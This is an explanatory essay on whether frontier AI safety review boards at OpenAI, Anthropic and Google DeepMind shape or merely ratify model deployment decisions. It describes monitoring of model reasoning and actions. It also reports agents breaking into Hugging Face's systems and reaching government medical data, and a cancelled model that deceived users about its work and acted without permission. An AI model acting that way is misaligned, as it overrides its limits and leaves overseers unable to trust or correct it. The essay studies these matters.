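# Do frontier AI safety review boards change deployment decisions or only ratify them?

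## Who reviews a frontier AI model before release, and who decides

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. Each generation has new abilities, some of them dangerous. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in software helps attackers as well as the people trying to fix those flaws. Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies describing the tests a model must go through before release and the protections the company will add if the tests reveal a dangerous ability.

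Someone then has to review the results before the company releases the model. The reviewers may be company staff, a committee of the company's board of directors, or an outside assessor, which is an independent organisation that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims. Any group that does this work is a review body. It examines a deployment decision, which is the decision about whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. People disagree about whether review bodies change these decisions or only approve what executives have already chosen, and the answer depends largely on who holds which powers.

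A deployment decision covers who gets access to a model and in what form. A company can open the model to everyone through a chatbot, sell access to programmers, give it to a few trusted testers or keep it for its own staff. It can also publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which lets anyone run the model and can't be undone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for review of several such decisions, including the release of any new frontier model, the internal use of a much more capable agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself), and changes such as letting customers retrain an existing model.

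### Capability thresholds and residual risk

The frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can control laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help. High models need safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development, even if the company never plans to sell the model. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or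 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a model released in September 2026, describes four tests for the High threshold in biology that compared the model with human experts. Astra scored about 56% on 322 virology questions, against roughly 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, below the experts' 54%. It passed the mark on three of the four tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to distinguish between models. A reviewer who distrusted the tests could have argued for or against a High classification. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution.

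When a company releases a model, it accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the phrase "acceptable level". Neither company quantifies its standard, so the release decision depends heavily on whose judgment of "sufficient" or "acceptable" prevails.

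### One release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff first run automated tests on a new model that the company wants to sell. They use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies or tests by outside specialists.

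If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. Staff use it to list the ways severe harm could occur, match safeguards to each, give evidence of how well the safeguards work and estimate the residual risk. The SAG considers both reports, along with what it knows about the risk from other companies' models. It can then recommend deployment, request more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The SAG's listed options don't include recommending that a model never be released, although repeatedly finding the safeguards insufficient would have much the same effect if executives listened.

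Under Appendix B of the framework, all of the SAG's recommendations go to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, can demand reports and review what the executives decided, and the board may reverse the decision or order a different course. But Appendix B does not require the committee or the board to consent before a launch. To reverse a disputed decision, directors would have to learn of it and choose to act, possibly with the model already in use.

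The review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is advisory. The decision-maker may reject its recommendation, so the review cannot by itself stop or change a release. Executives appoint the SAG's members for one-year terms, decide whom to reappoint, and choose the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. They may also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

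The need to act quickly in an emergency doesn't fully justify that last provision, since Appendix B separately provides a fast track for urgent cases. A better defence is that somebody must be accountable for the decision, and that the group could otherwise block a launch by failing to meet, a power nobody intended it to have. Either way, the provision allows an executive who expects a negative recommendation to bypass it.

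The SAG has some firmer powers earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. When staff are unsure whether the framework covers a particular model, the SAG makes the final decision. OpenAI also commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so if an executive overrules the SAG, there is a record. Employees may request a summary of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. OpenAI commits to publishing its own reasoning for major deployments, but does not commit to publishing what the SAG recommended.

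The SAG also depends on whoever prepares its evidence. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who assessed catastrophic risks from models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Whether the April 2025 rules still apply

When OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, it had no Critical model. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, though it did not quite promise to. There was a practical reason for an update, since version 2 left the responses to Critical thresholds unspecified, as the outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. In all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and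 security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The update does not seem to have come first. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. That document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on deployment. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, which was still in development.

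Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite under way. The new text had apparently not appeared by 1 September, when OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the words "Preparedness Framework" still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In November it described its safeguards from training through deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but no third version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December. Appendix B is probably still the governing text, and it very likely governed the Astra release.

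OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This complied with the instruction to halt only if the controls it announced in August count as the missing specification, and version 2 contains no test for that. In effect, OpenAI worked out the standard for a Critical model in the same weeks it was preparing one for release. That is less reassuring than a standard fixed in advance, because the people writing the standard knew which model had to pass.

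In the August and September posts, OpenAI also doesn't say what the SAG did, which an outsider would need to know to judge it. OpenAI uses "we" throughout, writing that "we" could not rule out the capability and that "we" believe the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't mention the SAG in any of the three posts. The SAG may have demanded every one of the new safeguards, or executives may have ordered them before it met.

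### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's review centres more on periodic reports covering all of its models than on single launches. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports go further than system cards because Anthropic has to give its reasons for continuing development and deployment.

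At Anthropic, internal experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and any deployment plans that follow from it. This gives a safety official a share in the decision, which nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. The procedure does not cover what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

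Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about the decision afterwards, with one exception. The Trust elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Both bodies must approve the Risk Report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

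Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a capability threshold may be deployed externally only after "the appropriate governance function" determines that the residual risk is acceptable. For the higher thresholds, that function must also consider a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. Read literally, this makes the review binding, but the framework does not identify the governance function. Its governance section is one paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment.

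Google (2026) gives slightly more detail in its yearly account of its AI responsibility work. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements it. The forum is presumably the "governance function" for most launches. If executives with a stake in the launch sit on the forum, its approval could be formally binding and still only confirm a decision they had already made.

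| Company and framework | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG, whose members executives appoint | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts and staff; usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No reversal step; board and Trust must approve first if marginal risk plays a major role |
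| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Unnamed "governance function", presumably the Launch Review forum | Not stated |

The last column covers only what the companies have written into these procedures. A board of directors can normally overrule its managers even if the safety policy doesn't say so. None of the three frameworks gives an outside assessor a vote on a release.

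The companies also differ in how easily a rival's behaviour can loosen the standard reviewers apply. Google DeepMind lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the ordinary factors in judging residual risk from misuse. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Anthropic sends any argument for loosening its standard on these grounds to its board and the Trust. At any of the three, a reviewer could approve a model they would have held back months earlier because a competitor had since released a similar one.

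### Influence and ratification

An organisation chart shows who may object to a release, but not whether an objection affects the decision. A review's influence is the difference between the decision a company made and the one it would have made without the review, which nobody observes. A review ratifies a decision when it approves what the company would have done anyway.

Suppose a company plans to release a model to all users on 1 June, but its reviewers ask for another round of misuse tests and the model is released on 1 July. The review may have caused the month's delay. But if the company's data centres would not have been ready before July anyway, the review had no effect on the timing, though the extra tests may have changed something else.

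Meeting minutes can also understate reviewers' influence. A team may change a model before review because it expects the reviewers to object, which is called anticipatory influence. For example, engineers might add a safeguard in March for this reason, and the reviewers might approve the model in May without comment. The minutes would then look like pure ratification. OpenAI's process gives teams ample opportunity to make such changes, since staff are supposed to start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has made a formal determination. But this influence is easy to overstate, because some of those engineers would have added the safeguard anyway, either because company policy requires it or because they thought it was a good idea.

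How much review appears to change therefore depends on what is removed in the comparison case. If the whole framework is removed, including its thresholds, nearly every safeguard on a dangerous model looks like an effect of review. A narrower comparison removes only the people who examine the model before release and keeps the company's thresholds, other staff, competitors and legal duties the same. This is a fairer test of a review body, but a much harder one to pass. A review body can fail it on a given release and still have done its job, because reviewers should ratify a plan that was already sound.

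Where review does have influence, its effects range from large to small. Roughly in order of how far they move a company from its original plan, the possible outcomes are:

1. Refusal. The company does not release the model. On paper this is rarely final. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless it adds measures that bring the risk down, so a refusal can turn into a long delay.
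2. Delay. The model comes out later than planned. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.
3. Restricted access. Fewer people get the model, or they get less of it. When Astra launched, OpenAI planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.
4. Added safeguards. Everyone gets the model on the planned date, with more protection around it. For Astra, OpenAI added automated monitoring that checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools for outside customers, at a significant cost in computing.
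5. Better evidence. The release itself stays the same, but the company knows more about what it is releasing, for instance because the SAG asked for a deep dive or because an outside assessor such as METR, one of four that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names, ran its own tests.
6. No change. The reviewers ratify the plan.

Restricted access and added safeguards often come through conditional approval, which requires changes. The order of outcomes is only approximate, because a permanent limit on who may use a dangerous function can matter far more than a two-week delay, and better evidence about one model sometimes leads to the refusal of the next. Outcomes can also be combined, as they were with Astra.

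Astra illustrates these kinds of outcome, but it is weak evidence that review caused them. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the preliminary test results and to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An executive without an advisory group might also have slowed down after that.

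## Three views of what safety review does

The public record on Astra doesn't show whether reviewers delayed the model or executives would have done so anyway. People draw different conclusions depending on how they think companies behave.

Critics of the companies tend to hold the ratification view, which is that reviewers mostly approve what executives want because executives appoint them, delay helps rivals, and a company can rewrite its own standards. On the anticipation view, review changes a good deal, but mostly before any vote, as teams fix the problems they expect reviewers to find, and most of the remaining effect comes through conditional approval. Supporters of the public-authority view argue that a private review body changes decisions only while the company permits it, so a government should decide instead. Someone could hold this view and still believe that anticipation works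 well at OpenAI today.

### The ratification view

OpenAI's executives choose the SAG's members and control the standards it applies. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews any proposed change to the framework, but OpenAI treats the group's opinion as another recommendation to the chief executive. An executive who dislikes a standard can therefore reject the SAG's advice about a model, or change the standard so that the SAG has no reason to give that advice. Only the board of directors could stop the executive from doing either.

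Even people who want companies to have review bodies recognize that internal ones have limited independence. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes how an AI company could build a board that reduces risk, and lists reviewing model releases among its possible jobs. They write that managers or directors can disband an internal board at their discretion, and that its members have less protection if they argue for something unpopular. Members also can't enforce their decisions, so they depend on good relations with the people they are supposed to check.

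One of their examples is Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, which had an eleven-member ethics board for policing technology. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine members resigned. A count of the board's approvals and refusals would miss this case because Axon never asked the board to decide. Google ended its outside advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, but that dispute was about the council's membership, not its advice.

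Schuett and colleagues' proposals also work as a checklist for independence, and OpenAI's group does poorly on it.

| Design choice | What Schuett and colleagues think makes a board more independent or effective | OpenAI's SAG |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A separate organisation under contract to the company | A group inside the company |
| Appointment | A special committee picks the first members, and the board picks later ones | Executives pick the members and the chair |
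| Removal | Only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for a substantive decision | One-year terms, with executives deciding on reappointment |
| Force of decisions | Binding by contract, with any right to override spelled out | Advisory |
| Money | Indirect funding, for example through a trust that the company pays years ahead | Executives decide the resources for carrying out the framework |
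| Information | Several sources that members can check against each other | Staff reports, plus outside opinions if the SAG wants them |

A company may have legitimate reasons to prefer an internal board. Insiders have easier access to information and understand how the company works, while an outside board may need a long time to gain either. Schuett and colleagues don't recommend a single design for every company. But on their account, a company that wanted candid objections would have to give up some control, and they expect many companies to refuse.

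Critics also point to the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's risky release if this doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, the company acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. OpenAI must also share information to support the last condition.

The clause is sensible in that heavy restrictions on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a poorly protected one. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and another developer's reckless release makes them easier to meet, because overall risk has already gone up and OpenAI's own contribution looks smaller. The minimum safeguards OpenAI must keep also fall with the rival's standards. If, on an invented scale, OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 and a rival releases a comparable model at 40, OpenAI could cut its safeguards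 to 45 and still be the more protective company.

The requirement of public acknowledgement is more useful because outsiders could at least see the cut. But the SAG also routinely considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not promise to announce when that factor changes a recommendation.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the clause for *Fortune*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote that "what really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". But several experts praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company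 of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see an update.

A company can change what reviewers look for, as OpenAI did in the same update. It stopped testing models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for instance in an election, and said it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies played down risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up on" them. A safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the decision, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. That is a fair point about testing, but the change still gave the SAG one less reason to object.

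Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training a model, and to refuse to deploy it, if the company couldn't guarantee proper safeguards, Futurism reported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company didn't feel it made sense "to make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays the *TIME* story.

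Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked only because he couldn't untie himself, whereas, on the ratification view, a company can undo any standard it sets for itself. Anthropic (2026) described the revision more favourably, as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

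Companies sometimes make their rules stricter. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, it also announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presents these measures as part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the breach. So a company that can rewrite its own standard won't necessarily weaken it.

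### The charge of ethics washing

Scholars were making a broader version of the ratification argument before any leading developer had a frontier safety framework. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines "ethics-washing" as "adopting the language of ethics to diminish public scrutiny and avoid regulations" that would force real concessions. It cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who as a graduate student at MIT saw firsthand how the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and other groups, produced recommendations. Ochigame reported that the recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda", because the Partnership reduced political questions about criminal justice to technical ones.

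In a chapter of the essay collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that ethics work inside companies usually does little good, even when the people doing it mean well. She says companies limit the formal mandates of ethics boards and staff philosophers, and also put less direct pressure on what people discuss, which tends to make the work cautious. A reviewer in this position might never be ordered to approve a model, but would still learn which objections are worth raising.

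*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, summarises the more recent literature on ethics washing, in which ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint" while product roadmaps and release cycles drive the actual decisions. Interviews and fieldwork at technology companies similarly suggest that staff responsible for ethics often turn it into managing a process, and that practitioners feel powerful institutions have taken responsibility away from them.

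All this explains why a company might want a review that changes nothing, but it is weaker evidence that frontier safety reviews change nothing in practice. Much of the critique is about statements of principle and general ethics boards, which rarely specify what would count as failing. A reviewer with a test score and a written threshold has stronger grounds for objecting than one with the principle "be socially beneficial". The structural argument is also limited, because knowing that OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the SAG doesn't show how often that happens, or how often the chief executive defers to the SAG.

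### The anticipation view

Teams change their plans before a review only if they can predict the reviewers' objections and an objection would have consequences for them. OpenAI makes objections fairly easy to predict. It sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model has crossed a capability threshold, and an appendix to the framework lists arguments that could justify a release despite the risk of misuse. For example, staff might show that users can't get dangerous help from the model, or that monitors will catch them before they do much harm. The appendix suggests tests for each argument, so engineers can work toward passing them months before the SAG meets.

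An objection has less obvious consequences when the review is advisory. However, the SAG can ask for more evidence, which takes time, and OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning. Schuett and colleagues list other forms of pressure that work without legal force. Board members can publish their decisions or threaten to resign, and employees can threaten to leave, which is serious at a company short of talent. An executive might fix a problem early to avoid these consequences.

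People who promoted safety frameworks hoped for this kind of effect. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who developed the basic idea of such policies with METR in 2023 recalls that the first goal was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on reducing risk. If a company's policy forbids training a model with a given ability without certain protections, someone has to build those protections before the company can train the model.

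This argument supports the policy more directly than it supports the review body. It supports both only if staff would take the threshold less seriously without someone checking, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

Review bodies can also do a lot without refusing a release. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could write the company's general release strategy. The strategy might favour access through the company's own servers over publishing a model's weights. It might instead call for staged release, in which the company releases a smaller model first and watches for misuse, as OpenAI did with its early language model GPT-2. Schuett and colleagues also credit an internal committee at DeepMind with "a key role" in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes ethics committees, with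 Adobe and Sony as examples, that review project proposals and give teams feedback and guidance. Changes are usually easier to make at that stage, and they don't appear as refused releases.

Past reviews can influence later releases too. OpenAI expects many safeguards to carry over from one deployment to the next, so most deployments may need few new ones. If reviewers insisted on a filter for dangerous biology questions in one model and the company kept it in the next five, the records would show one conditional approval followed by five easy ones, even though the reviewers' demand affected all six releases.

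OpenAI's account of August 2026 shows how much can change before a launch. The company already required monitoring for some training runs and tests of its stronger models, and on 7 August it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. The system inspects the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The extension came nearly four weeks before Astra's release, so anyone who looked only at the final decision would have missed it. But a threshold in the framework triggered the extra monitoring, and OpenAI doesn't connect it to the SAG in its account.

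The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in relying on teams to anticipate objections. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Teams can't prepare for objections to problems they haven't noticed, and with frontier models those problems may be the worst ones.

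Schuett and colleagues warn that if other teams rely on the board's work, "they might assess risks less thoroughly", which would be especially harmful if the board has time only for a quick check. They think clear expectations and good incentives could reduce this effect. The anticipation view predicts the opposite effect, but both could occur in the same company.

### Why a refusal rate can't settle it

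Suppose a company plans 100 releases, 30 of which would fall short of its safety standard without review. Teams know that a board will examine their plans, so they fix 27 of the 30 beforehand. The board refuses 2 of the other 3 and wrongly approves the last one. Review has changed 29 releases, even though the board refused only 2% of the plans, which looks like ratification.

A board with no anticipatory influence could have the same refusal rate. At a company where teams ignore the board, all 30 inadequate plans arrive unchanged, and the board refuses 2 and approves 28. An outsider who could count inadequate releases would notice the difference between this company and the first. But at a third company, teams might fix 27 plans because they fear lawsuits or take pride in their work, and would do so even without a board. That company would have the same number of refusals and inadequate releases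 as the first.

| | Teams expect the board to object | Teams ignore the board | Teams fix problems anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plans that fall short | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Plans fixed because of the board | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans fixed for other reasons | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Plans the board refuses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inadequate releases | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Releases that review changed | 29 | 2 | 2 |

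For the first two companies, the arithmetic is easy to write in general terms. Let *f* be the share of plans that fall short at first, *a* the share of those that teams fix because they expect review, and *r* the share of the remainder that the board refuses. Then:

- refusal rate = *f* × (1 − *a*) × *r*
- share of releases that review changed = *f* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*]

Where teams expect objections, *f* is 0.3, *a* is 0.9 and *r* is two-thirds, which gives a refusal rate of 0.02 and a changed share of 0.29. Where teams ignore the board, *f* is still 0.3, but *a* is zero and *r* is one-fifteenth, so the refusal rate and the changed share are both 0.02. An outsider who sees only the refusal rate cannot work out *f*, *a* and *r* from it. High approval rates at institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on human subjects before it starts, are hard to interpret for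 the same reason.

As *a* rises towards 1, refusals disappear. If teams had fixed all 30 plans in advance, the board would have refused nothing and changed 30 releases. This helps explain why a low refusal rate is poor evidence for the ratification view. It is also a problem for the anticipation view, which is consistent with any record of approvals, including that of a board that everybody ignores. People who hold that view need evidence from before the review, such as earlier versions of the release plan or testimony from the engineers who changed it.

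The example also makes two assumptions that favor review. The first is that no team becomes careless because it relies on the board. If five teams skipped repairs they would otherwise have made, and the board missed the problems, review would have made five releases worse. The second is that every fix is equally important, when one serious flaw that gets through could matter more than 27 small repairs.

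### The public-authority view

In late September 2026, after news that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests, Jasper Jackson published *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* in *Transformer*, a publication about AI (Jackson, 2026). He agreed with the decision and gave OpenAI credit for it, but found it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all".

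Some of Jackson's reasons are specific to OpenAI. It had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and after its agents accessed Australian government medical data, it seemingly took weeks to tell officials. His main argument applies to every developer. A company has a financial incentive to offer the best model, and OpenAI's customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI kept making good decisions, Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and companies further behind would have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns and catch up. Jackson concludes that unless governments assess models and decide whether they are safe to release, the public must rely on "the good intentions of companies that have every reason to behave recklessly".

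This argument is harder to rebut than the ratification view because it holds even if review bodies work. A perfect review process at OpenAI would still have no power over a model from Google or Meta, and OpenAI could abolish it next year. Jackson doesn't assume bad faith. He considers the suspicion that OpenAI cancelled the launch to generate interest, and replies that many people in the industry sincerely fear what they are building. He adds that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so the announcement was a risk for OpenAI.

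The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulatory input, as Semafor reports. Their view deserves some weight because they know the pressure firsthand, but it also gives them an excuse for not slowing down. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had earlier defended Anthropic's policy wrote that the case for such policies "heavily depends on them translating into regulation". On this reading, company review was supposed to be an early version of what the law would later require. In 2025, after developers had published promised safety documents late or not at all, Bogen similarly told Goldman and Kahn that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

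OpenAI's dispute with the *Financial Times* over its preparedness team bears on the same point. Constantin notes that both sides agree that senior staff in different parts of the company are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to get outside consent for this arrangement, whether it is better or worse than a single team.

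Schuett and colleagues describe a middle course between company review and a government decision, in which a company signs a contract with an outside board and agrees to be bound by its rulings. Their model is the Oversight Board that Meta set up to rule on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for the board, which had an annual budget of $20 million. In 2023 it was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions. A company under such a contract could still ignore the board, but it would risk liability for breaking the contract. That is the worst legal consequence it would face, and no company has to sign such a contract.

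So Jackson is probably right that private review, at least in the form frontier developers use now, needs the company's continuing permission. He says much less about whether a government would decide better. A public authority could also end up ratifying company decisions, if officials relied on the company's own test results or approved a risky model for fear of falling behind another country. Jackson's example also complicates his case, since the company decided not to launch despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

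### Where the views disagree about facts

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a private company may impose on other people. But the three views also make different predictions, and evidence could in principle settle several of them:

- Whether plans change before review, and why. If the anticipation view is right, early plans should differ from the ones reviewers see, and staff should be able to trace many of the changes to objections they expected. On the ratification view, most changes would have other causes.
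- What executives do with advice they dislike. The ratification view predicts that they will overrule it, bypass the reviewers or water down the conditions, especially just after a rival's launch. OpenAI's internal records of the SAG's reasoning could answer this for one company.
- When standards change. A company that loosens a rule shortly before a model would have failed it gives the ratification view good evidence. A company that loosens one because of new test results, with no launch at stake, gives it much less.
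- What happens to reviewers who object. If they keep their seats and their colleagues go on raising problems, the executives' power of appointment matters less than critics think.
- How much would happen without any reviewers. Lawsuits, customers and fear of another Hugging Face might produce the same safeguards, in which case both the anticipation view and the reviewers get too much credit.
- Whether governments decide differently. The public-authority view needs cases in which officials restrict a model that the company would have released, or hold a careless developer to a standard that a careful one had adopted voluntarily.

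## Releases that were stopped, delayed or restricted, and what caused it

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had intended to launch in October. Few public cases come as close to a frontier developer refusing outright to release a model. The decision is somewhat hard to explain if review boards only ratify launches, since a company with a better model and waiting customers should then find a way to approve the release.

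### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* report that broke the story. The model wrote better than OpenAI's earlier models and finished more difficult tasks without human help, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

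OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, but changed its decision after an objection. Without the test results, it would very probably have gone ahead, because the model was more capable and the launch was so near. It is much less clear whether a review body influenced the decision.

The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. It quotes Jain's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. No public account seems to credit either of them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the final decision himself or delegated it. Jain may well sit on the SAG, in which case reporters could have been describing its work without naming it.

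There is some reason to think the SAG should have been involved. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, it said such a model could cause severe harm if an attacker misused it or if it took unauthorised action by itself. It said models like this need "a very high standard for alignment", meaning that they should reliably behave as people intend. If GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as GPT-6, which seems likely, its habit of exceeding instructions was a weakness in the safeguards that the SAG is supposed to judge. Dishonesty alone doesn't take a model across a capability threshold, because deception is not one of the three kinds of ability that the framework tracks. Staff might also have withdrawn the model before anyone wrote a Safeguards Report. That could have been anticipatory influence, or just engineers dropping a model they thought was bad.

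The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects scientists' responses. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought OpenAI was clearly right to withhold it. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the scores or the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed an existing standard or failed one that OpenAI had recently raised.

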